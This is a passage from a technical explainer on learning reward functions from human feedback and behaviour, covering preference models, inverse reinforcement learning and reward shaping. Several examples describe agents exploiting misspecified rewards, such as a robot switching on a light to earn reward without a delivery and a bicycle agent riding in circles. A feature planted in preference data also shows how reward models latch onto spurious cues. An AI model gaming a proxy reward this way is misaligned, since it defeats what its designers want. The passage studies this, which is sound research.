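A press of the off switch gives the robot evidence beyond the reward that the designer wrote. After seeing that written reward, the robot gave a probability of only 0.06% to the candidate reward under which a fall is worth −50. Under R1, the climb is worth 6 and staying put is worth 0, so with β = 1 a person would press the switch 0.25% of the time. Under the candidate, the climb is worth −2, and they would press it 88% of the time. If the press and the written reward count as independent evidence, one press therefore raises the candidate's probability to about 18%.

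Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot may be wrong about which options the person had. Suppose a wheelchair user shows the robot the way by taking the ramp. If the robot assumes the user could have taken the stairs, the demonstration is almost four times as likely under the costly-fall candidate as under R1. But if the user's only alternative was to wait, the demonstration is equally likely under both candidates, and the robot should learn nothing about the stairs from it.

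Taking rewards and punishments literally can also mislead, because people tend to judge a robot against what they expected of it. Jeon and colleagues therefore interpret a punishment as a preference for the expected behaviour over the actual one. The kind of feedback a person chooses is informative too. For example, someone who switches a robot off has decided that a gentle push wouldn't be enough. When Jeon and colleagues let a robot choose which kind of feedback to request, demonstrations were most useful early on and comparisons were most useful later, for fine-tuning.

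### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

Learning rewards this way depends on a formula for how people choose between clips, and the usual one may be wrong. It assumes that people compare clips by their total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which every step has a reward of −1. In one clip an agent takes two steps towards its goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the formula predicts that people are equally likely to choose either, though most would presumably prefer the first.

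They propose that people respond to the quality of the decisions, which they measure by the clip's regret:

regret(σ) = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)], the sum being over the steps in the clip,

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / [1 + exp(regret(σ₁) − regret(σ₂))].

The two formulas can disagree sharply when luck is involved. Compare a clip in which the courier takes the stairs and falls with one in which it delivers by the ramp. The totals under R1 are −10 and 5, so the usual formula predicts that people almost always prefer the ramp. But the stairs were the right decision and have a regret of 0, while the ramp has a regret of 1, so the regret formula predicts that 73% of people prefer the clip with the fall. That seems unlikely when they have just watched the courier fall. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either total reward or regret, depending on their training and how the question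 is asked.

Their experiment avoided luck altogether. Participants learned a delivery game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid, earning 50 for reaching its destination and losing 50 for hitting a sheep, with small costs and bonuses along the way. The researchers collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people and measured how well each formula predicted answers that it hadn't been fitted to:

| Formula | Average loss (lower is better) |
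|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 |
| Total reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret formula predicts better, but neither formula predicts individual answers very well. With enough data, both led to near-optimal policies, and the advantage of regret was clearest in small datasets. The experiment covers only one game, whose rewards the researchers had taught the participants.

One remedy is to fit the reward model with the regret formula, but this takes a lot of computation because regret depends on the optimal values, which change whenever the reward model does. Knox and colleagues approximated these values from a stored collection of policies, but doing this for a large language model remains a research problem.

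Using the wrong formula may do less damage than expected. Knox and colleagues (2023) show that someone who assumes answers are based on total reward, when they are based on regret, learns the optimal advantage instead of the reward. An exact optimal advantage has the same optimal policies as the true reward, so the courier would still take the stairs.

A learned approximation is riskier, because adding a constant to every step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length but can affect whether the agent finishes the task. The agent can circle forever if driving in a circle earns a positive total, and it heads for any available ending if every circle loses points. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 simulations to compare an agent that treated the learned function as a reward with one that simply took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 runs,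 and in 73 of those, whether the best available circle had a positive or negative total predicted which one did better. Including clips that continue past the end of a task, where the reward is known to be zero, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead try to reduce the mismatch by getting people to follow the formula. Showing participants the total reward or regret of each clip worked well, but this requires already knowing the true reward. Teaching them a formula also worked, although in a follow-up with a new task the training had no effect for one of the formulas, possibly because participants were tired. Rewording the question takes the least effort, but it had a significant effect only for some formulas in some settings.

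### Annotators who want different things

Fitting a single reward model also assumes that everyone has the same preferences. Suppose that R1 is the true reward for 60% of the people in the courier's building, but that a fall lowers the reward by 50 for the other 40%, who would have to clean up after it. If everyone is asked whether the robot should take the stairs or the ramp, and nobody makes a mistake, 60% choose the stairs. The Bradley-Terry model fits this split by giving the stairs log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 more reward than the ramp.

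But averaged over everyone, the stairs are worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−2) = 2.8, and the ramp is worth 5. The reward model gives the worse option the higher reward because it treats a real disagreement as random error, and because a vote doesn't record how much each person cares. More votes from the same people would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise.

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell call such unrecorded differences "hidden context" and propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each option instead of one number. If the range for the stairs were wide, the developer would know that some people might object strongly, and a cautious system could choose the ramp. The range doesn't settle whose preferences should count, because that isn't a statistical question.

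Annotators may not report their own preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have. They suggest treating annotators' answers as survey responses, which depend partly on how the survey is designed.

### Features that merely accompany good answers

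Even if everyone agrees and the formula is right, the reward model may learn the wrong explanation for people's answers. Suppose a light over the office door turns green whenever a parcel arrives. Every clip that people like ends with a green light, so a model that rewards green lights predicts their answers perfectly. A robot trained on this model can then earn reward by switching on the light, even if no parcel arrives. In 2023, Tien and colleagues reported this kind of failure in simulated control tasks, where reward models that predicted held-out comparisons well could still produce poor behaviour when an agent optimised them.

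In language models, the equivalent of the green light may be an answer's length or its agreement with the user. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted such a feature in a set of human comparisons by inserting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones.

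That is a strong temptation. If the insertions were independent, a rule that picks the response with the phrase, and guesses when both or neither have it, would be right 80% of the time. An ordinary reward model trained on the original data is right only about 71% of the time. Yang and colleagues then tested the reward models on pairs in which the phrase appeared equally often on both sides:

| Reward model | Accuracy with original data | Accuracy with planted phrase |
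|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| GoalRM | 71.1% | 62.2% |
| InfoRM | 70.8% | 66.8% |
| CausalRM | 72.3% | 70.6% |

Yang and colleagues' own method, CausalRM, splits the language model's internal summary of a response into two parts and computes the reward from only one of them. A second network is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the split is adjusted to make those predictions fail. The two parts together must still be enough to reconstruct the summary, and a further penalty discourages keeping unneeded information in the reward part. The aim is for the reward part to hold whatever makes a response better, and for the other part to hold things like length and style.

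The results are good, but the training cannot guarantee everything the word "causal" implies. The method learns from the same comparisons as an ordinary reward model. If a planted phrase appeared in every preferred response and no rejected one, those comparisons could not distinguish it from real quality. The phrase would help predict preferences, so training would push it into the part that determines the reward. Ruling the phrase out would require other evidence, such as pairs of responses that differ only in that phrase.

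Reward models with similar accuracy on comparisons can also have very different effects on the policies trained with them. On two sets of mathematics problems, InfoRM picked the better solution 66.1% of the time on average, compared with 67.9% for the standard reward model. Yang and colleagues' initial language model answered 66.9% of the problems correctly. It answered 67.8% correctly after training with the standard reward model, but only 48.0% after training with InfoRM.

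## How is a reward function inferred from behaviour?

People's behaviour reveals a lot about what they want, even when nobody asks them to compare clips. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) finds a reward function that explains given behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds good behaviour for a given reward function. Russell (1998) posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave it its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

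Researchers have since used IRL to study animals, teach robots, and look for goals in trained language models. Skalse and Abate point out that these uses have different requirements. A robot that only has to imitate someone can use a wrong reward function if the imitation is good, but a researcher who wants to know what the person cares about needs the right one.

### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

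Suppose someone steers the courier robot by remote control and always takes the stairs. Which reward functions make that optimal? Ng and Russell's basic answer covers rewards that depend only on the state. An action is then optimal if the states it leads to are worth at least as much, on average, as the states that any other action leads to. Call the observed action in each state action 1, and let Pₐ(i) be the list of probabilities that action a leads from state i to each other state. In the form that Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give, the condition is

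(P₁(i) − Pₐ(i)) (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every state i and every other action a.

Here R lists the rewards of the states, P₁ is the full table of probabilities for the observed actions, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists the value of each state under the observed policy, so the inequality compares average values. For the courier, it comes down to two conditions:

0.8 × (stairs delivery) + 0.2 × (fall) ≥ ramp delivery

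0.8 × (stairs delivery) + 0.2 × (fall) ≥ waiting

R1 satisfies both, since 6 is more than 5 and more than 0. So does a reward of 1,000 for falling and nothing for anything else. A reward of zero for everything satisfies the inequality for any behaviour in any environment, because 0 ≥ 0. It makes every policy optimal, so it gives a robot no reason to choose one action over another.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* uses the word "degeneracy" for this surplus of solutions. Ng and Russell added two criteria to choose among them. They preferred rewards that make the observed action much better than the next-best one, and rewards that are zero in most states. They also capped the size of every reward, since otherwise multiplying all of them by a million would look like an improvement. The algorithm maximises

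Σ (gap between the observed action and the next-best one) − λ Σ |R(s)|,

where both sums run over states and λ sets how strongly it prefers zeros. This is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly. With a cap of 10, the courier's operator gets these rewards:

| λ | Stairs delivery | Fall | Ramp delivery | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
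| 0.3 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No reward in the table resembles R1. At λ = 0.1, a fall earns as much as a delivery, because rewarding every result of taking the stairs makes the choice look as decisive as possible. At λ = 0.9, the result is again the all-zero reward. The criteria are reasonable ways to choose a single reward function, but nothing in the operator's behaviour supports them.

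Komanduru and Honorio exclude the all-zero reward by requiring the observed action to score at least 1 higher than every other action in every state, then choosing the smallest rewards that satisfy this. That gives the courier 1.25 for a stairs delivery and 0 for everything else. They also study the case where the algorithm must estimate the transition probabilities from data. If the observed action can score higher than the others by a clear margin, the number of samples needed grows roughly with the square of the number of states. If it can only tie, no finite number of samples is guaranteed to be enough, since even the smallest estimation error can make it score lower.

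### Doing as well as the expert

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up on recovering the reward function and aimed for a policy that does as well as the expert's. They assume that the true reward has the weighted-feature form that designers often use, R(s) = w · φ(s), with known features but unknown weights. A policy's feature expectations are the discounted amounts of each feature that it collects on average:

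μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

The expected return is then w · μ(π). If a robot's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, and the absolute weights sum to at most 1, the two returns differ by at most ε. This is true for any such weights, so the robot doesn't need to know which ones the expert has. The algorithm looks for a match as follows:

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations from demonstrations, and start with an arbitrary policy.
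2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

At the end, some mixture of the collected policies comes within ε of the expert's feature expectations. To follow this mixture, the robot picks one policy at random at the start, using the mixture's probabilities, and keeps to it. A person can instead inspect the policies and choose one.

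Abbeel and Ng tested this on a simulated motorway, where one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. In the "nasty" style, the aim was to hit as many cars as possible. The demonstrator was colliding with other cars about 12% of the time and the selected policy about 13%, and the learned weights rewarded collisions. In another style, the demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. The selected policy did the same, but its weights gave collisions a small positive reward. The policy imitated the driver well even though the learned reward did not match what the driver cared about. In a separate test on a large grid, the algorithm needed far fewer demonstrations than methods that copied the expert's actions directly.

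A robot that matches an expert also copies their mistakes. If the courier's operator has the reward R1 but mistakenly takes the ramp 27% of the time, a robot that matches their feature expectations will too. To do better than the operator, the robot needs a theory of which choices were mistakes.

### Allowing for noise

The Boltzmann formula provides one. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir combined it with Bayes' rule in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*:

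P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × Π exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a')),

where the product runs over the demonstrated actions, the sum runs over the available actions a', and Q* is calculated with the candidate reward R. As in inverse reward design, every candidate gets a probability. Listing all possible reward functions is impossible, so the algorithm takes a random walk among them. It changes one reward slightly, updates the optimal policy, and accepts or rejects the change in such a way that it visits each reward function in proportion to its probability.

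Suppose β = 1 and two candidates are equally likely at first: R1, and a version of R1 in which the penalty for a fall is 50. Each time the operator takes the ramp, the odds in favour of the second candidate are multiplied by 3.7, so after three ramps R1 has a probability of only 2%. If the operator then takes the stairs once, the probability of R1 rises to 94%, because someone who thought the penalty was 50 would almost never take the stairs.

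This works if the operator's errors are random. Suppose instead that the operator's reward is R1, but they wrongly believe that one climb in three ends in a fall. They will take the ramp every time. After ten such choices, the robot's odds are over 400,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong reward function, the one that penalises falls more heavily.

In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues proposed another way to handle noise. Many policies can have the same feature expectations, so they chose the most random one, meaning the one with the highest entropy, to avoid assuming anything the demonstrations don't support. If nothing in the environment is random, each trajectory's probability is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

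Their extension to environments with chance multiplied this weight by the probability of the luck involved, which treats the operator almost as if they could choose to be lucky. Under R1, a lucky climb gets a weight of 0.8 × e¹⁰ and the ramp gets e⁵, so the formula predicts the stairs over 99% of the time. Ziebart and colleagues fixed this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy, in which each action can depend only on what has already happened. The prediction falls to 73%, the same as for a Boltzmann-rational operator. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes maximum causal entropy as the most popular formulation of IRL.

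The model consists of three equations:

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a'))

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γV(s')]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

This differs from Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 only in the last line, where the logarithm of a sum replaces the maximum. To fit a weighted-sum reward, the algorithm computes the policy for the current weights and compares its feature expectations with the expert's. It raises the weights of features that the expert collects more of than the policy does, lowers the others, and repeats.

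The last line matters when there is more than one decision. Suppose one corridor leads to a single door and another leads to ten equally good doors, and a delivery through any door is worth 6. Ignoring discounting, a maximum-causal-entropy operator values the first corridor at 6 and the second at 6 + log 10 ≈ 8.3, so they take the second 91% of the time. A Boltzmann-rational operator takes each equally often. If a real operator splits their trips evenly, the maximum-causal-entropy algorithm will infer that the first corridor carries some extra reward.

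Economists have studied the same problem for decades as dynamic discrete choice, for example to infer what workers value from the jobs they accept. In their model, each action comes with a random bonus that the person sees but the analyst doesn't, and the person picks the action with the highest total value, including the bonus. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that if the bonuses follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, with mean zero and the right scale, this model gives exactly the three equations above. The bonuses also explain the corridors, since the best of ten random bonuses tends to be larger than a single one.

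The two versions predict the same behaviour, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them, but a robot should respond differently depending on which is true. If the operator's ramp trips are errors, a helpful robot should always take the stairs. If the operator had private reasons for those trips (perhaps the parcel was fragile that day), the robot would be wrong to treat the ramp as a mistake.

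Economists usually pin down the rewards by fixing the reward of one reference action. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that, even without this step, the logarithm of each action's probability works under the model as a reward function that leads to the same choices. For the courier, these logarithms are −0.31 for the stairs, −1.31 for the ramp and −6.31 for waiting. They correctly put the stairs 1 ahead of the ramp, and shifting them so that waiting is zero gives back 6, 5 and 0. This relies heavily on the model, because an analyst has to assume the form and scale of the noise and know the discount factor.

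### When the person knows that a robot is learning

So far, the person has simply been doing the task. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues treat the person and the robot as players in a game. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Because the reward depends on what the person wants, a robot that watches someone fetch coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee rather than to want coffee itself.

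In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts by assigning equal probability to every θ from 0 to 1. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.52. Someone working alone should make two paperclips, which are worth 1.04, rather than one of each, which are worth 1. But a robot that sees two paperclips, and assumes that the person is working as if alone, learns only that θ is above 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, for a total value of 92 × 0.52 = 47.8. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that they value both about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. This choice lowers the value of the person's own work by 0.04 but raises the total by more than 3. One of each is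 the best first move whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

Standard IRL algorithms assume that demonstrators act as would be best if no one were watching, so they can miss what a good teacher is trying to convey. Conversely, a robot built to assume that people are teaching it may infer too much from the actions of someone who is just working.

Actions that are worse for the task can also be informative by accident. *Human irrationality* describes a person standing near a hole, with two rewards of different sizes beyond it. A rational person moves away from the hole regardless of which reward is larger, so the robot learns nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. The robot can learn from this only if it knows the person is an optimist.

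### One behaviour, opposite goals

Could a robot work out someone's biases and their reward function together, just by watching? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it can't without further assumptions. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including all of the person's biases. The robot sees only the behaviour. Suppose it has watched the courier's operator for years and knows that they always take the ramp:

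| Planner | Reward function | What a robot maximising that reward does |
|---|---|---|
| Rational, but believes one climb in three ends in a fall | R1 | Takes the stairs |
| Rational | R1, but a fall costs 50 | Takes the ramp |
| Picks the worst action | The negative of the reward in the row above | Takes the stairs |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the ramp, 0 otherwise | Takes the ramp |
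| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the ramp, 0 otherwise | Takes anything but the ramp |
| Takes the ramp whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything |

Every row fits the behaviour perfectly. Watching the person in more environments often helps with other kinds of ambiguity in IRL, but not with this one, because a rational planner with a reward function and an anti-rational planner with the negative of that function behave identically in every environment.

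Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can be used to compute it, so they can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a short program can turn the behaviour into any of the last three rows, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. These degenerate explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a short program, so the true explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.

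The word "about" allows for a constant difference in length that depends on the programming language. That difference can matter, because a preference for simplicity usually halves a theory's probability for every extra bit, so ten bits would make one explanation roughly a thousand times as likely as another. One could even design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest, but that would assume the answer. There is no obvious reason why "pick the best action" should take fewer bits than "pick the worst".

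Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation we would endorse is more complicated than the degenerate ones. For instance, it has to specify how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate and for wine. This is a conjecture supported by informal arguments, and the result about opposite goals doesn't depend on it.

Getting this wrong could lead to high regret. If a robot can't rule out any reward function, then whatever policy it follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible. Asking the person doesn't settle the matter either, because their answers are more behaviour to interpret, and people's judgements of their own rationality can change with something as small as the order of the questions.

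### Assuming that people are roughly rational

People infer one another's goals all the time, and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share some assumptions that we didn't get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. Their result rules out learning a reward function from behaviour with simplicity as the only assumption, but leaves open how much one has to assume.

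One option is to give the algorithm a list of known human biases. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An algorithm that accounts for people's tendency to underestimate how long things take can infer that the student wanted to finish. One that attributes the behaviour to a preference for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they can do it again. A better list of biases helps. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced them.

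Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, predicting what a person would do given a map and a reward function. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and tested two further assumptions separately. In one version, they first trained the network on 7,000 tasks with the true rewards provided. In the other, they first trained it to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

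The "people" were twelve simulated demonstrators in small grid worlds: an optimal one, two that gave in to or planned around temptation, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one and an underconfident one, plus a noisy version of each. The table gives the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner earned using the inferred reward:

| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six noisy demonstrators | All |
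|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimality | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network, learning biases with some known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learning biases from an optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Network, learning biases from a random start | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner, assuming near-optimality | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. The result from the random start comes close to demonstrating Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Without any information that the demonstrators were trying to do well, the network inferred almost worthless rewards. Yet when the researchers moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 64% for the network that started out optimal. A developer who chose between the two by predictive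 accuracy would have picked the one that inferred worse rewards.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the accuracy lost by replacing an exact planner with a neural network far outweighs the benefit of learning the demonstrator's biases. For the optimal demonstrator, the exact planner earned 98% and the bias-learning networks 87% to 89%. Their conclusion is fair for demonstrators without noise, but the exact planner did so badly on several noisy ones that its overall average is lower than the networks'. Real people are noisy, so the comparison may favour learning more than the paper suggests.

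Real people are also harder to learn from than these simulated demonstrators. The networks learned from 8,000 demonstrations, and each simulated demonstrator had the same bias in every task, whereas a person may be overconfident about driving and timid about money. The most successful version also needed training tasks whose true reward was already known. For a robot learning from people, someone would have to decide what those people really wanted in the training tasks, which is itself a normative assumption.

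## Which different reward functions have the same optimal policy?

None of the methods so far recovers a single exact reward function, so it helps to know which errors leave the optimal policy unchanged. The simplest is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. If all the courier's rewards double, every policy's expected return doubles too, so the stairs still have a higher expected return than the ramp.

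Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked what a designer can add to a reward function without changing the optimal policy. Designers often add rewards to guide an agent towards its goal, and these can backfire, as in the boat race. Klassen (2016), in teaching slides of the same title about that paper, quotes a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm were training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

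### Bonuses that cancel out

A much smaller problem shows the same thing. There are two places, A and B, and a goal. From A the agent can only go to B. From B it can go back to A or on to the goal. Reaching the goal earns 20 and ends the task. Nothing else earns a reward, and γ = 0.9. An agent that starts at A and goes straight to the goal earns the 20 on its second step, so its return is 0.9 × 20 = 18, while an agent that circles between A and B forever gets nothing.

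Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 9 for every arrival at B, because B is on the way to the goal. The direct route is now worth 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 27. Circling earns the bonus on every second step and is worth 9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 47, so the optimal policy is now to circle for ever.

Potential shaping avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

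to the reward for each step. With potentials of 0 at A, 10 at B and 0 at the goal, the agent still gets 9 for reaching B, but it pays 10 when it leaves:

| | Original reward | Plain bonus | Potential shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step from A to B | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Step from B to A | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Step from B to the goal | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Return from A, straight to the goal | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Return from A, circling for ever | 0 | 47 | 0 |

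The deduction on leaving is larger than the bonus on arriving because it comes one step later, and 10 discounted by one step is 9.

The same cancellation happens with any potentials and on any route. The shaping rewards along a trajectory add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. In a finite environment the potentials are bounded, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀).

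Every trajectory from a given starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount, whatever the agent does and whatever happens by chance. From A, the change is 0. From B, the return falls by 10, from 20 to 10 for finishing and from 0 to −10 for circling. Since the change is the same for all policies, their ordering and each policy's regret stay the same. Klassen points out that a nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward is therefore nearly optimal for the original. The argument doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it holds in every environment with the same states and discount factor.

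The idea is older than the 1999 paper. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace it to work by Porteus in 1975, and credit Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with extending it to potentials that change over time. The terms still cancel if the potential at each step is the one in effect at that step.

### Where the task ends

When a task can end, the potentials may not cancel, so Skalse and colleagues require every terminal state to have a potential of zero. Suppose A had a side exit that ended the task for a reward of 0, and the designer gave that exit a potential of 30. The agent would earn 0.9 × 30 = 27 for taking the exit, and no later step would subtract it. The agent would therefore take the exit instead of collecting its 18.

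Adding a constant to every reward can change the optimal policy for the same reason. If a task never ends, adding c to every step is a form of potential shaping in which every state has the potential −c/(1 − γ), so it doesn't change the optimal policy. But if the designer adds 3 to every step until the agent reaches the goal, where the rewards stop, circling is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30, which is more than the 3 + 0.9 × 23 = 23.7 for going straight to the goal. Knox and colleagues encountered the same problem with learned reward functions.

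The courier robot makes one choice and stops, so potential shaping can only add the same number to the rewards for all four outcomes. It must also add that number to the reward for waiting, or the robot gets an extra reason to move.

### Choosing the potential

Shaping can't improve the best policy, but it can make that policy easier to find. The ideal potential for a state is V*(s), its value under the best behaviour. In the loop, V* is 18 at A and 20 at B. Shaping with these values gives a reward of 0 for going from A to B, 0 for going from B to the goal, and 0.9 × 18 − 20 = −3.8 for going back to A, so an agent that looks only at its next reward makes the right choice.

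These shaped rewards, averaged over next states, equal the optimal advantages. The exact optimal advantage is therefore the true reward after shaping, which explains why Knox and colleagues found that it has the same optimal policies as the true reward.

A designer who knew V* wouldn't need to train anything, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Klassen describes an experiment from the 1999 paper in which an agent crosses a grid and loses 1 point per step. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The agent makes roughly 0.8 steps of progress per move, so a reasonable potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. Ng and colleagues report that potentials like this can shorten learning substantially. A bad estimate can slow learning by steering the agent's early exploration towards the wrong places, but it doesn't change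 the optimal policy.

### Every other bonus fails somewhere

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward F doesn't have the potential form, then for some environment and original reward, adding F makes a suboptimal policy optimal.

The reason is easiest to see when F depends only on where a step begins and ends. Let T be a terminal state, and set Φ(s) = −F(s, T), which is the only potential that could account for the bonuses on steps into T. If F isn't potential shaping, then some step from s₁ to s₂ breaks the formula, and rearranging gives

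F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, T) ≠ F(s₁, T).

In words, going from s₁ to the end by way of s₂ gives a different total bonus than going there directly. In an environment where s₁ offers exactly these two routes, the original rewards can be chosen so that the route with the smaller bonus is better by half the difference between the bonuses. Adding F then makes the originally worse route optimal.

This proof relies on being able to choose the environment and the original reward, so it doesn't show that a particular bonus is harmful in a particular environment. If the bonus for reaching B in the loop example were 4, circling would be worth 21.1 and going straight to the goal would be worth 22, so the optimal policy wouldn't change. But if there were one more place to pass through between B and the goal, the direct route would be worth only 4 + 0.81 × 20 = 20.2, and the agent would circle. A designer who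 will use a reward function in unknown environments should therefore stick to potential shaping, while one who knows the environment can also use other bonuses that leave the optimal policy there unchanged.

### Moving reward between lucky and unlucky outcomes

Once the transition probabilities are fixed, only the average reward for each action in each state matters. Skalse and colleagues use the name S'-redistribution for a change that keeps these averages. In plainer words it is successor redistribution, since it moves reward between the possible successors of an action. Two reward functions differ by successor redistribution if, for every state s and action a,

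E[R₁(s, a, s')] = E[R₂(s, a, s')], the average being over next states s' with the probabilities τ(s' | s, a).

Let R2 be the same as R1 for the ramp and for waiting, but give the courier 5 for arriving by the stairs and 10 for falling. R2 is absurd as a description of what people want, because it rewards a fall more than a delivery. But the expected reward for taking the stairs is still 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6, so every policy has the same expected return as under R1, and the ranking of policies is unchanged. The courier can choose whether to take the stairs but not whether it falls on them, so it can't act on its reward for falling.

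By contrast, a change that looks much less serious does alter the optimal policy. If the reward for a stairs delivery drops from 10 to 8 and the rest of R1 stays the same, the four outcomes still rank in the same order, with a stairs delivery first and a fall last. But the stairs now average 4.4, less than the ramp's 5, so the optimal policy switches to the ramp. Ranking the outcomes correctly is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for getting the right policy when chance is involved.

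Successor redistribution also allows any change to the reward for a transition that never happens. If the robot can't fall on the ramp, the reward for falling there could be a million. These freedoms depend on the transition probabilities being right, so R2 would be a dangerous reward function for a robot on slippery stairs.

### When the whole ordering is the same

Skalse and Abate prove that, for a given transition function and discount factor, two reward functions rank all policies identically if and only if some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and successor redistribution turns one into the other.

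One direction is clear from the above. The other follows because J is linear in the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy makes each transition.

Suppose J₁ and J₂ rank all policies in the same way, and that J₁ doesn't give every policy the same score. Take the best policy and the worst one. Any other policy π scores somewhere between them under J₁, so it ties with some lottery that picks the best policy with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. An ordinary policy exists that makes every transition as often as this lottery does, so the lottery has a place in the ordering. Since the orderings agree, π and the lottery must tie under J₂ as well. Linearity then gives

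J₂(π) = p × J₂(best) + (1 − p) × J₂(worst).

So J₂ = cJ₁ + d for some constants c > 0 and d.

It remains to explain the constant. The reward function D = R₂ − cR₁ gives every policy the same return, d. Then D must also give the same return for every way of continuing from any state the agent can reach, or else a policy could raise its total by switching to the better continuation. Call that common return V(s). Since no action is better than any other,

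E[D(s, a, s') + γV(s')] = V(s) for every action a.

Rearranging shows that the average of D is V(s) − γE[V(s')], which is potential shaping with Φ = −V. Any part of D that doesn't affect its average is successor redistribution.

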